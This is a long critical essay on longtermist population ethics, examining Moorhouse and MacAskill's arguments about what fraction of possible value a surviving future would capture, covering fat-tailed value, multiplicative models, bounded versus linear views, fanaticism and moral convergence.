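Moorhouse and MacAskill begin their case with analogies to wealth, city sizes, citations of scientific papers and the cost-effectiveness of global health programmes, which all have fat tails. They then turn to reports of extreme experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky described a bliss during his epilepsy for which "one could give up ten years of life". He said it lasted a few seconds. If it lasted five, the trade would make the experience about 60 million times as valuable,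 second for second, as the rest of his life. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either man would have made the trade, and a memorable sentence in a memoir or a novelist's account of his illness is poor evidence for such a large number.

A preliminary survey asked people to compare their most intense experience with their second most intense. More than half said the first was at least twice as intense, and many gave much higher ratios. If intensity follows a power law, the chance that someone's strongest experience is at least *r* times as intense as the second strongest is *r*^-α, where a smaller α means a fatter tail. Taken literally, the survey answers imply that α is about 1, since that is the value at which half of the ratios would be 2 or more. With a tail that fat, the average intensity would be infinite unless intensity had some upper limit.

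But the result depends on people being able to judge ratios between remembered feelings. People may say "twice as intense" when they just mean "clearly more intense", and nobody has a unit for checking the answer. Intensity may also not be proportional to value. And we can learn little from human memories about minds that no one has built, where Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the highest peaks might be.

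Some evidence points the other way. Under the Weber–Fechner law, the perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus. Forethought finds some indication that pleasant feelings behave similarly. If they do, doubling the cause of a pleasure adds only a fixed amount to the pleasure. The two patterns could coexist if the law holds within each kind of experience while the kinds differ enormously in how good they are. For example, Forethought suggests that holding a newborn might be many orders of magnitude better than eating ice cream, even though holding newborn twins is less than twice as good as holding one baby.

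People's choices also count against the stronger claim. Forethought asks readers to compare ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives with three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Three days is a little under a thousandth of ten years, so anyone who thinks the best possible experience is several thousand times better than their own best should choose the three days. To Forethought, the ten years seem better, or at least not clearly worse. In its straw polls, people generally refused a 50–50 gamble between death and an indefinitely long life of the best possible experience, though a wish not to die could explain this.

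Our evolutionary history is a reason not to rely too much on these choices. An animal can lose all its future offspring in a few minutes by being killed, but it can't gain as much in that time. There was therefore stronger selection pressure for terrible pain than for great joy. Minds with a different history might have joys as intense as our worst pains. If so, people who turned down "the best possible experience" would not have known how good it could be.

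These arguments mostly assume that experience is what matters. If wellbeing consists of getting what one wants, we would need to know whether a being with much stronger desires gains more from satisfying them. If beauty is good in itself, we would need to know whether the deepest possible appreciation of it is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. Forethought has no method for answering either question and remains agnostic about Extremity of the Best. Agnosticism seems right for ratios above a thousand. More modest ratios need much less evidence, and Moorhouse and MacAskill's claim that few uses of resources come within a factor of two of the best is easier to believe.

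### The claim that we might capture 10^-20 of the value

In a post for the *Existential choices debate week*, tylermjohn gives the most extreme version of the argument, on which humanity may capture as little as 10^-20 of possible value. The first premise is that moral value follows a power law across the things people like and want to promote, so a very small subset of them is many orders of magnitude more valuable than the rest. The second is that our descendants won't converge on the right values. If both are true and human desires shape the future, people will mostly create things from the long, low-value part of the distribution.

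The post motivates the power law by comparing three ways to arrange 86 billion neurons, as one human, 430 rats or 86 billion nematodes. It claims that one of these is probably vastly more valuable than the other two. The nematode figure is wrong, because the best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so 86 billion would make about 285 million worms. The larger problem is that the size of the gap depends on how value grows with brain size, which nobody knows. If value is proportional to the number of neurons, the three arrangements are equally good. If it grows with the square root of that number, the rats are worth about 21 times as much as the human, and the worms about 17,000 times as much. If it grows with the square, the human is worth 430 times as much as the rats. *On moral scaling laws* describes several possible relationships, including one in which larger brains are less active for their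 size and value grows more slowly than the number of neurons. None of the gaps calculated here is close to 10^20.

The figure of 10^20 appears elsewhere in the argument, as an estimate credited to Bostrom of how much more efficiently the best computers could use matter than brains do. But a civilisation that wanted ordinary human lives, cathedrals or chess could use those computers too, if it accepted these things in digital form. The gain would then raise the value of ordinary goals along with the best one, leaving the ratio between them unchanged. Only a civilisation that insisted on biological life would miss this gain. The gain also looks much smaller in the population table, where digital life multiplies the lives per century by 10^4 on Earth or in the Solar System and by 10^9 in the Milky Way.

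The post adds that computers could run only the parts of a human brain needed for pleasure, for a gain of at least a few more orders of magnitude. This gain does depend on which goals people pursue, because most would not want their descendants replaced by pure pleasure. But it is much smaller, and it matters only if pleasure is what makes a life valuable.

It is also not enough to show that nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless. In Forethought's example, almost no arrangement of matter is a working car, but General Motors still makes cars because it is trying to. We need to know how good the *likely* uses of resources are, and that depends partly on whether people deliberately aim for the best. The post avoids part of this objection by considering only things that people like, but it still needs the second premise to conclude that we would miss the best of them.

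The scale also rules out an average of 10^-20, unless some futures are worse than extinction. By definition, there is a one in ten thousand chance of a future worth at least 1, which alone adds at least 0.0001 to the expected value. Without negative futures, *F* is therefore at least 0.0001, however fat the tail is, and the scale ratio is at most about 40,000 when *S* is 0.8. A *typical* surviving future could still be worth 10^-20, because the value ratio has no such limit.

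### When one mistake costs most of the value

The third argument treats the value of the future as a product of several factors. In a comment on *Good v. Optimal Futures*, a reader called athowes modelled it as resources × values × efficiency. On this model, even a civilisation with immense resources and superb technology achieves almost nothing if its values are bad enough. The argument does not require vast numbers of galaxies or extraordinary pleasures.

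Moorhouse and MacAskill extend the idea to the many moral questions a future society might get wrong. They compare such a society to a person who has good friends, interesting work and plenty of money, but also severe depression. Her wellbeing may be closer to the average person's than to that of someone for whom everything goes well. They suggest that moral mistakes could have a similar effect on a society, and could persist even in common-sense utopia without anyone there noticing.

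An otherwise good future could fall far short of the best in how it treats digital minds, which might far outnumber biological people. If humans own digital minds like any other software, those minds could be much worse off than they might have been, even if they don't suffer. Owning a being with moral status may also be wrong even if it enjoys its work. But giving digital minds full rights is risky too, because a fast-growing digital population with votes would soon control society. If human values are distinctively important, most of what matters could then be lost.

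Mistakes about wellbeing can also go either way. Today, hedonists and people who value friendship and knowledge for their own sake give similar advice on how to help someone. But a civilisation that can design new kinds of minds would have to choose between the two views. It could fill the universe with machines that feel bliss but have no freedom or relationships, or with people who lead rich and difficult lives. If it chose the wrong view, it would waste nearly all the value it could have created. Space settlement raises a similar problem. A civilisation could divide the galaxies equally, let the first arrivals keep them or leave them as nature reserves, and each option would be a catastrophe on some moral view.

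Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model to show how such questions combine. The value of a future is the product of independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth (1/2)^5, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48. Only about 1.6% of futures are worth at least half as much as the one at the 99.9th percentile. A future can also score high on average across the factors and still have a low value. If four factors are 1 and the fifth is 0.01, the average is about 0.8 but the product is 0.01.

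In the model, the best feasible future is the one at the 99.9th percentile, although Moorhouse and MacAskill define it elsewhere as the 99.99th. With five factors, using the 99.99th percentile raises the best value from 0.48 to 0.64 and cuts the share of mostly-great futures from 1.6% to 0.6%. The table uses the 99.99th percentile and varies the number of factors.

| Factors | Average value | Best feasible value | Average as a share of the best (*F*) | Mostly-great futures |
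|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 4.4% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.64 | 0.049 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.009 | 0.08% |

With five factors and *S* at 0.8, the scale ratio is about 78. The model's result therefore depends heavily on the number of separate factors, and nobody has a principled way to count them. For example, the treatment of digital minds could be one factor or a dozen.

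James Brobin, who also wrote a *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (2026), thinks the model supports a much more extreme conclusion than MacAskill draws. He argues that with hundreds of factors, the average future could have only about 10^-20 of the value of a near-best one. The average product does fall that low after about 67 factors. But the best feasible future, measured as the 99.99th percentile, also gets worse, because almost no future scores well on all of so many factors. The average never falls below about 0.0008 of the value of the best feasible future, and beyond roughly 120 factors the average is higher. With 200 factors, fewer than one future in a million is as good as the average, because a few extraordinarily lucky futures contribute nearly all of it. At that point, *F* is no longer a useful measure of how ordinary futures compare with the best.

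### Changing the toy model's assumptions

The five factors may not be independent, and the results improve if they rise and fall together. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also be wise about wellbeing and space. In the extreme case where all five factors always have the same value, the average future is worth 1/6 instead of 1/32, and about 13% of futures are mostly great instead of 0.6%. If three factors move together and the other two move together separately, the average is 1/12 and the mostly-great share is about 4%. So even when the factors are strongly correlated, most futures fall well short of the best.

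Factors can also conflict, which makes good futures look closer to the best by making the best worse. Suppose there are only two factors, freedom and safety, and each gain in one is an equal loss in the other. The average product falls from 1/4 to 1/6, but the best achievable value falls further, from 1 to 1/4, because no society can have full measures of both. The average future achieves two-thirds of the best, and about 71% of futures are mostly great.

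The assumption that each factor is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1 matters at least as much. If future societies usually do fairly well, so that each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.8 and 1, the average product of five factors is 0.59. Moorhouse and MacAskill give examples of serious mistakes, but don't estimate how far below 1 a typical society would score on each factor. They point out that people with many different moral views see today's world as deeply flawed, from socialists who object to extreme inequality to environmentalists who object to the loss of species. These objections give reason to doubt that a society would score close to 1 on every factor, but they don't show that a score of 0.01 is as likely as 0.99.

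The choice to multiply the five factors matters most. If we average them instead, complete failure on one factor lowers a future's value by only a fifth of the maximum. The average future is then worth 0.5, the best feasible one is worth about 0.92, and 62% of futures are mostly great. So the same mistakes, with the same probabilities, can make mostly-great futures rare or common, depending on how we combine the factors.

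It is natural to multiply some components of value. On the total view, total value is the number of lives times their average wellbeing, so neither can make up for the absence of the other. It is less obvious that happiness, freedom and diversity should be multiplied. A world of happy, free and nearly identical people seems worse than a varied one, but many people would say it has lost only some of its value, not nearly all of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill find a lognormal pattern in personal wealth, which shows that products of many factors are common but doesn't show that moral value is such a product.

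Brobin's main objection is that a product of numbers between 0 and 1 can never be negative. In the model, the worst mistake makes the future worthless, but a real civilisation could do far worse. His examples are spreading suffering wildlife across the universe, denying moral consideration to digital minds and punishing wrongdoers excessively. Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale allows for futures worse than extinction, so the objection applies to the toy model and not to how they define value.

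Allowing one of the model's five factors to be negative changes the results considerably. If the treatment of digital minds, for example, can fall anywhere between −0.5 and 1, a third of all futures are worse than extinction and the average value halves to about 0.016. If the range is −1 to 1, half of all futures are worse than extinction and the average is exactly 0, so guaranteeing survival would add nothing in expectation. We can't let every factor go negative, because the product of two negative factors is positive, so a society that was cruel in two different ways would count as good.

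A better version multiplies the amount of resources by a quality score that can be negative. On a linear view, spreading from one galaxy to 20 billion then makes a good civilisation 20 billion times better and a cruel one 20 billion times worse. Brobin concludes that efforts to increase humanity's power could do harm. Allowing negative futures also removes the lower limit of 0.0001 on *F*. *F* could then be close to 0 even if few surviving futures are mediocre, because very good and very bad futures could nearly cancel out.

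## How the ratio depends on the theory of value

The largest ratios so far depend on linear views. If more of the same good thing eventually adds very little, a good society around one star may already have most of the value possible. We can't learn from astronomy whether it does, so estimating the ratio also requires moral theory.

Moorhouse and MacAskill classify moral views by how likely a mostly-great future is on each view, assuming that humanity survives and that people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes because those outcomes are best. A view is fussy if this probability is very low, say below 1%, and more easygoing the higher it is. Linear views are fussy, and Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most views with an upper limit on value are too.

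### Four futures under three theories

We can compare theories by measuring how much good each future contains, with common-sense utopia as the unit. We assume that every well-settled star system holds one unit, so a fully settled Milky Way would hold about 2 × 10^11 units and a fully settled accessible universe would hold 10^22. We also assume that settling the whole accessible universe well is the best feasible future, and we leave out anything bad for now.

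On a linear view, a future with *x* units is worth *x*/10^22. For a bounded view, Forethought gives the formula

V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

where each v is one individual's wellbeing and f is a function that always rises but never passes some limit. One such function is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which starts out almost straight and levels off towards 1. If we scale it so that common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, it becomes

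V(*x*) = tanh(*x* ln 3) = (9^*x* − 1)/(9^*x* + 1)

One utopia is worth 8/10, or 0.8, and two are worth 80/82, or about 0.98. The second adds less than 0.2, and a third would add about 0.02.

A logarithmic view lies between the two. Value has no limit, but at large scales each tenfold increase in size adds the same amount, so a future is worth ln(1 + *x*)/ln(1 + 10^22).

| Future | Units of good | Linear | Logarithmic | Bounded |
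|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia | 1 | 10^-22 | 0.014 | 0.80 |
| Two common-sense utopias | 2 | 2 × 10^-22 | 0.022 | 0.98 |
| Well-settled Milky Way | 2 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^-11 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Well-settled accessible universe | 10^22 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The value ratio for common-sense utopia is 10^22 on the linear view, about 73 on the logarithmic view and 1.25 on the bounded view. The scale ratio changes as well. Suppose that *S* is 0.8, that one surviving future in a thousand is a well-settled universe and that the rest are common-sense utopias. The scale ratio is then about 4,000 on the linear view, 270 on the logarithmic view and 1 on the bounded view, where perfecting the future and guaranteeing survival are about equally large problems. Someone who is unsure which theory is right has to combine these figures, which is itself difficult.

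A limit on value also weakens the argument that a civilisation must find the best use of its resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the civilisation can then make up for inefficiency with scale. If it gets only a thousandth as much good from each star system, it can settle 3,000 of them and still reach a value of 0.997.

They leave out views like the logarithmic one because they think such views share nearly all the problems of bounded views and are also fanatical. But in a universe with 10^22 star systems, the logarithmic view never prefers a chance below 1.4% of the best future to common-sense utopia, so it is hardly fanatical in practice. They also leave out views on which value grows faster than resources, which would accept a high risk of extinction for the chance to settle space slightly faster.

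### The case against linear views

Most people would find the linear view's ranking of some gambles absurd. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a choice between common-sense utopia for certain and a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise. By the figures in the table, the gamble is 10^17 times as good as the utopia on the linear view. On the bounded view, the gamble is worth 0.00001 and the utopia 0.8. Probably few people would choose the gamble, even with a 0.1% chance of success.

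This is good evidence against a value ratio of 10^22, but much weaker evidence for a ratio of 1.25. Refusing a 0.1% chance implies only that common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.001. Someone with the logarithmic view would also refuse at 0.1%, but would accept at 2%. The refusals would show that common-sense utopia is a mostly-great future only if people also refused a 50–50 gamble, and that choice is much less obvious.

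The general objection to linear views is that they lead to fanaticism, which Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, defines as the view that for every good outcome, a tiny chance of some enormous good is better. The accessible universe limits how enormous the good can be, so on our linear view a chance below 10^-22 is never better than common-sense utopia. But this threshold is too low to help much, because one chance in a billion billion of a well-settled universe is still 10,000 times as good as the utopia.

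The problem also arises outside thought experiments. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2020) compares work on the far future with work on the near future, allowing for our influence to fade over time. He finds that the case for the far future is robust if we maximise expected value, but that on some plausible empirical assumptions it depends heavily on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Anyone who refuses to base decisions on such probabilities may have much less reason to care about the largest futures.

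Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that a linear view is only about how good outcomes are, so someone could hold it and also accept a rule against fanatical gambles. This answers the charge that linear views require reckless behaviour, but it doesn't address the view that the gamble is *worse* than common-sense utopia, and the scale from 0 to 1 depends on which of the two is better.

### What a limit on value costs

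Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, use a story to show that avoiding fanaticism has a drawback. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years and works with probability 0.999. He keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

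Every swap looks like an improvement, but the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that there are only three ways out:

- **Recklessness.** For any sure thing, however good, an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize is better.
- **Timidity.** In some cases, no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny fall in its probability.
- **Non-transitivity.** *A* can be better than *B*, and *B* better than *C*, without *A* being better than *C*.

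A theory that ranks gambles by expected value is timid if and only if it sets an upper limit on value, and otherwise it is reckless.

Suppose the devil makes the same offers to a civilisation that starts as a common-sense utopia. On our bounded view, the civilisation should accept the first swap, which raises the expected value from 0.8 to about 0.999. The second would turn ten star systems into a hundred but lower the expected value to 0.998, so the civilisation should refuse it. It should also refuse to go straight from ten star systems to the whole accessible universe for the same 0.1% risk. On the linear view, it should keep swapping until the universe is full, which takes 22 swaps and leaves a 97.8% chance of success. Many people would prefer the linear view's advice here.

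Limits also make small harms matter too much in some gambles. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a coin toss decides between a long happy life and a short period of misery:

| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | 10^10 years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| *B* | 10^80 years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If 10^10 years is already close enough to the limit, *A* is better. One extra second of misery then outweighs making a happy life 10^70 times as long, even though heads and tails are equally likely.

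Recklessness has its own paradoxes. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8, and so on. Its expected value is infinite, so whatever you won, you would want to give it back for another ticket. Beckstead and Thomas also show that, on very weak assumptions, anyone who accepts recklessness must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite good. That preference violates continuity, one of the conditions that the scale from 0 to 1 requires. Fanaticism is a serious objection to linear views, but it doesn't refute them, because the alternatives are strange too.

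### A limit on the value of the whole universe

If value has a limit, the limit might apply to the total value of the universe, including whatever exists beyond the region we can observe. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this the most natural kind of bounded view, but think it is linear in practice. The universe is probably so large that it contains a vast number of other civilisations, so humanity can change its total value only slightly. A short enough piece of a smooth curve is almost straight, so within the range humanity can affect, twice the resources would produce about twice the value.

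The argument works for some curves, such as *x*/(*x* + 0.25), which also gives a common-sense utopia a value of 0.8 in an otherwise empty universe. If the rest of the universe already contains 10^30 units of good, humanity's *x* units raise the total value by about 0.25*x*/10^60. A well-settled accessible universe then adds about 10^22 times as much as common-sense utopia, just as on a linear view, and the logarithmic view also becomes linear.

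But it doesn't work for tanh, Forethought's example function. With our scaling, once the total is large, each extra unit of good closes eight-ninths of the remaining gap to the limit. Common-sense utopia therefore adds 0.89 as much value as a well-settled universe would, however much good exists elsewhere. For it to work, humanity's contribution has to be small compared with the distance over which the curve bends, and it may not be, even if it is small compared with the universe.

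This gives an easygoing view a way out only if the rest of the universe is good on balance. If it is bad on balance and badness has no limit, the total is on a part of the curve that never levels off. Every star system that humanity fills with good lives then offsets about the same amount of badness, and the well-settled universe is again about 10^22 times as valuable as the utopia. Even a small chance of this outweighs everything else in the calculation, because so much more is at stake. Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusion therefore holds unless badness has a limit too.

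Applying the limit to the whole universe also makes our choices depend on things we can't affect. Beckstead and Thomas argue that greatly improving hundreds of millions of lives in extreme poverty can't be trivial just because things went well in remote galaxies long ago. They also imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. Its people can choose an option that benefits everyone alive if the official history is true, or one that benefits only a few people if the conspiracy theory is true. If the past was good, the world is already close to the limit and further benefits add almost nothing. The second option can therefore be better, even though the conspiracy almost certainly never happened.

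### A limit on the difference humanity makes

The limit could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes, measured from what the universe would contain without us. What other civilisations create then wouldn't count towards the limit. This supports an easygoing view only if the limit is low. If it took a million well-settled universes to reach 80% of the limit, humanity would always be on the nearly straight part of the curve, and common-sense utopia would again be worth about 10^-22.

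Moorhouse and MacAskill object that views of this kind violate stochastic dominance. One prospect stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one. For example, suppose aliens elsewhere will fill either ten star systems with good lives or none, with equal probability, and humanity chooses between a safe option and a risky one.

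| Option | If there are no aliens | If aliens fill ten star systems |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Humans fill 1, total 1 | Humans fill 1, total 11 |
| Risky | Humans fill 12, total 12 | Humans fill 0, total 10 |

If we apply our bounded function to what humans add, the safe option is worth 0.8 and the risky one about 0.5. But the risky option leads to a universe with 10 or 12 good star systems, and the safe one to a universe with 1 or 11. For any total, the risky option is at least as likely to reach it. Someone who chooses the safe option accepts worse prospects for the universe so that humanity can be sure of contributing.

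Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, find the same problem in individual altruism. In their example, Jon hears of a landslide and hopes it is severe, because he could then save six people while 14 died, instead of saving two while one died. He wants to make a large difference more than he wants the world to go well. They argue that when people are also averse to risk in the difference they make, their choices can violate stochastic dominance. People who maximise the expected difference avoid this. The violations come from treating each further unit of difference as worth less than the last, which any upper limit on its value eventually requires.

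Such preferences can also defeat a goal that everyone shares. Suppose that a million civilisations each choose between one good star system for certain and a fair coin toss for twelve. With our bounded function, each prefers the certain one, so together they produce a million good star systems. If they all tossed the coin, they would almost certainly produce about six million.

Greaves and colleagues claim only that preferences like these can't be pure benevolence, not that it is wrong to care about making a difference. A defender of the easygoing view could therefore say that we may be partial to our own civilisation, as parents are to their own children. But then 0.8 measures how well the future goes by humanity's own standards, and an impartial observer could give the same future a very different value.

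### Adding up good and bad

If we accept a limit on the value of the difference humanity makes, we still have to decide how to apply it to futures that contain both good and bad. We could subtract the bad from the good and apply the limit to the result (joint aggregation), or apply it to the good and the bad separately and then add the two values (separate aggregation).

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare 10 units of good and 1 of bad with 5 units of good and none of bad. The two methods agree on the second option, which is worth V(5), or 0.99997 with our function. They disagree on the first:

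- Joint aggregation gives V(10 − 1) = V(9), which is even closer to 1, so the first option is slightly better.
- Separate aggregation gives V(10) + V(−1), which is about 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the first option is much worse.

The five extra units of good add less than 0.0001 because the total is already near the limit. The single unit of bad counts almost in full because it is the first unit of bad.

The difference is much more striking at large scales. Suppose humanity settles all 10^22 star systems and everything goes well except in one, which contains as much bad as common-sense utopia contains good.

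| Future | Linear | Bounded, joint | Bounded, separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia | 10^-22 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Settled universe, nothing bad | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Settled universe, one bad star system | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Settled universe, one star system in ten bad | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

Under separate aggregation, a single bad star system, one part in 10^22 of the universe, reduces the universe's value by 80%. The same fraction of the world's $400 trillion of wealth is about four-millionths of a cent. The last column also assumes that badness has a limit of −1. If badness has no limit, the future with one bad star system is slightly worse than extinction, and the future in the row below is catastrophically bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that separate aggregation is fussy, because almost no civilisation would be free enough of bad things to avoid such losses.

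That conclusion depends on the civilisation being enormous. Suppose 1% of everything a civilisation produces is bad. With separate aggregation, the civilisation is worth about 0.79 if it fills one star system and 0.96 if it fills three. Beyond that, more good adds little while the bad keeps building up. The value falls to 0.5 at 50 star systems and to 0 if the civilisation fills the accessible universe. Separate aggregation is therefore fussy only about large civilisations. Moorhouse and MacAskill think widespread space settlement is feasible and even likely. But someone who expects most surviving civilisations to stay small could use separate aggregation and still think mostly-great futures are common.

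### Objections to joint aggregation

Joint aggregation avoids this problem at any scale, and Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that it probably leads to an easygoing view. Their main objection to it is what they call "scale tipping". Suppose that one unit of good exactly makes up for one unit of bad. A future with a million galaxies of good and a million galaxies of bad is then worth 0, the same as extinction. If we add a common-sense utopia around one more star, the total rises to one unit and the future is worth 0.8, so one star system in about 400 quadrillion is enough to make the future mostly-great.

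This is strange, but much of the strangeness comes from assuming that equal amounts of good and bad cancel out completely, which linear views also assume. On a linear view, adding a utopia to the balanced galaxies is exactly as great an improvement as creating one in an empty universe. Joint aggregation adds only the claim that creating one in an empty universe would achieve most of what is possible. For anyone who already believes that, the odd result comes from the cancelling. The case also requires good and bad to balance almost perfectly, which is extremely unlikely.

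There is also a bounded view that avoids scale tipping, proposed by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, which multiplies average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off. One more utopia barely changes the average across two million galaxies, so the balanced future stays close to 0. But if we count everyone in the universe, this view also becomes linear in practice, so it too has to be applied to the difference humanity makes.

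If badness has no lower limit, a universe full of suffering is about 10^22 times as bad as common-sense utopia is good. Forethought points out that a chance of about one in 10^22 of such a future would then be enough to make humanity's survival bad in expectation. *F* would be negative, and the easygoing view would favour extinction instead of making survival the priority.

A lower limit would prevent this, but Forethought finds any such limit very implausible. It gives the example of a future in which the whole solar system supports a huge number of beings in excruciating pain. A new technology would either bring civilisation to a painless end before the suffering starts or multiply the number of victims by ten. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, we should use the technology only if the chance of the painless end is above 90%. (Forethought gives the condition as *p* below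 0.1 and defines *p* as the chance of the painless end, but the condition is correct only if *p* is the chance of the outcome with more victims.) If badness instead has a limit of −1 and follows the same curve as goodness, the original future is worth −0.8 and the one with ten times as many victims is worth almost exactly −1. We should then use the technology whenever the chance of a painless end is above 20%, even if it would probably create ten times as many victims.

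### Views that give no single number

All of these theories give every future an exact value, but many people's moral views don't. Moorhouse and MacAskill call completeness (that any two futures can be compared) "a very substantive assumption" and leave open how their argument would change if many can't be. They also note that some people reject the idea of impartial goodness.

Suppose someone prefers common-sense utopia to any gamble with less than a 30% chance of the best feasible future, and prefers the gamble when the chance is above 95%. Between those figures, she thinks neither option is better, but they aren't equally good either. For her, common-sense utopia has a range of values from 0.3 to 0.95, so the value ratio is anywhere from about 1.05 to 3.3. Common-sense utopia is then neither definitely mostly great nor definitely worse than mostly great, so her view isn't clearly fussy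 or easygoing. Moorhouse and MacAskill count only views that give exact answers when they conclude that most plausible views are fussy.

Someone who rejects completeness can still be sure that common-sense utopia is better than a 0.1% chance of something greater. She can therefore reject a ratio of 1,000, even if she can't say which ratio is right.

### Which step to deny

Someone who wants to defend an easygoing view with exact values should accept that linear views are fussy and that a limit on the value of the whole universe probably doesn't help, but deny that scale tipping is a good enough reason to reject joint aggregation. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe the remaining views as a "narrow slice" of the possibilities, but that slice can still contain the most plausible view. The easygoing view fits the common judgement that a happy, free and abundant world would be most of what we could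 hope for. Its defender also has to accept the violations of stochastic dominance, which I think are a more serious problem than scale tipping.

She also needs a lower limit on badness, but it doesn't have to be the same size as the upper one. Suppose the worst possible future is worth −100 and the curve starts out equally steep in both directions. In Forethought's example, the larger hell is then almost exactly ten times as bad as the original, so we should again use the technology only if the chance of a painless end is above about 90%. The implausible results return only for much larger hells, such as when suffering spreads from 1,000 star systems to 10,000 and the value hardly changes. If every other surviving future is a common-sense utopia, survival is good in expectation as long as the chance of the worst future is below about 0.8%. With a limit of −10,000, that chance would have to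 be below about 0.008%.

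## Whether people in the future would steer towards the best outcomes

People could reach a mostly-great future even if only a tiny share of possible futures are mostly great, so that share alone doesn't determine *F*. We also need to know how likely people are to aim for such a future, or to end up there for other reasons. Carmakers, for example, hit a very narrow target because they aim at it, while wings evolved more than once without anyone aiming for them.

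Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, considers three ways people could reach the best outcomes. Most people could come to want whatever is best and work towards it, a minority could want it and trade with everyone else, or people could reach it while pursuing other goals. In his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill had put *F* below 0.01. These arguments raised his estimate to close to 0.1, and after analysing them further he settled on 0.05 to 0.1. That range is an overall judgement and isn't calculated from probabilities for each route.

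### If most people aim for what is best

Most people would steer towards the best future only if they agreed on what is good, were right about it and cared enough to act on it. They would also have to want what is best *whatever it turns out to be*. Someone who helps the poor because she thinks it is best, but would carry on if she learned that something else was better, doesn't have this motive. If the target is narrow, people loyal to today's causes will probably miss it.

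The case for convergence starts with how much people already agree. Almost everyone values health, wealth and freedom, and many moral disputes are really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. Advanced AI could settle many factual questions and point out mistakes in reasoning. It could also let people simulate what they would think after millions of years of reflection. If this led everyone to the same conclusions, even a dictator might eventually choose the best future. Forethought found that a surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed this.

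A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of *Beyond Existential Risk*, gave another reason to expect convergence. People who want to do whatever is best, but are unsure what that is, can pool their information. Agreement theorems suggest that their moral beliefs would then become more similar, and so would the futures they choose. Pooling information wouldn't reconcile people with fixed goals, such as someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows. The theorems also assume that people start from the same prior beliefs, which is doubtful in ethics, and they don't show that the shared conclusion would be right.

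Present agreement may not last, because theories of wellbeing that have similar practical implications today would favour very different lives once people can design new kinds of minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to a random walk. If two people start with the same view and each changes it at random, the expected distance between their views grows with the square root of time, so reflecting for a hundred times as long leaves them ten times as far apart. But a random walk includes no pull towards the truth, so the model assumes that reflection doesn't make views converge, which is what it is supposed to test.

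The abolition of slavery and the spread of democracy are weak evidence that moral progress will continue. People judge the past by today's values, so history tends to look like progress to them whatever caused it. Many of these changes also happened because the victims of an injustice campaigned against it. The roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day can't campaign, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain.

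Forethought's main argument against convergence applies whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may strike most people as alien. People could learn them and not care or, if believing a moral claim always motivates people to some extent, choose not to learn them. If there are no such truths, people can at best converge on what they would want after ideal reflection, which would require settling a great many details in the same way. Two people who both became classical utilitarians could still disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. If the best experiences are far better than the rest, each would think the other was wasting almost all the potential value.

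The argument about details is strong only if value per unit of resources is fat-tailed. If many different experiences were almost as good as the best, rough agreement would be enough. The possibility that people would ignore the moral truth means that convergence isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't follow that convergence is unlikely.

Forethought also doubts that humans would converge with each other but not with AIs or aliens. Shared human preferences are too vague to pick out such a narrow target, so people would have to converge because of something other minds could also respond to, such as the strength of the arguments. In that case AIs might converge too, and a future under their control could be very good.

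### What the very rich would spend their money on

People might also devote most of the world's resources to moral aims without caring about them very much. Suppose a person's utility is

U = f(x) + g(y)

where *x* is what she spends on herself and *y* is what she spends on moral aims. Each extra dollar she spends on herself adds less than the one before, while g is roughly a straight line. Economists call such preferences quasilinear. As she gets richer, she reaches a point where another dollar adds more to her utility if she spends it on moral aims, and every further dollar then goes to them.

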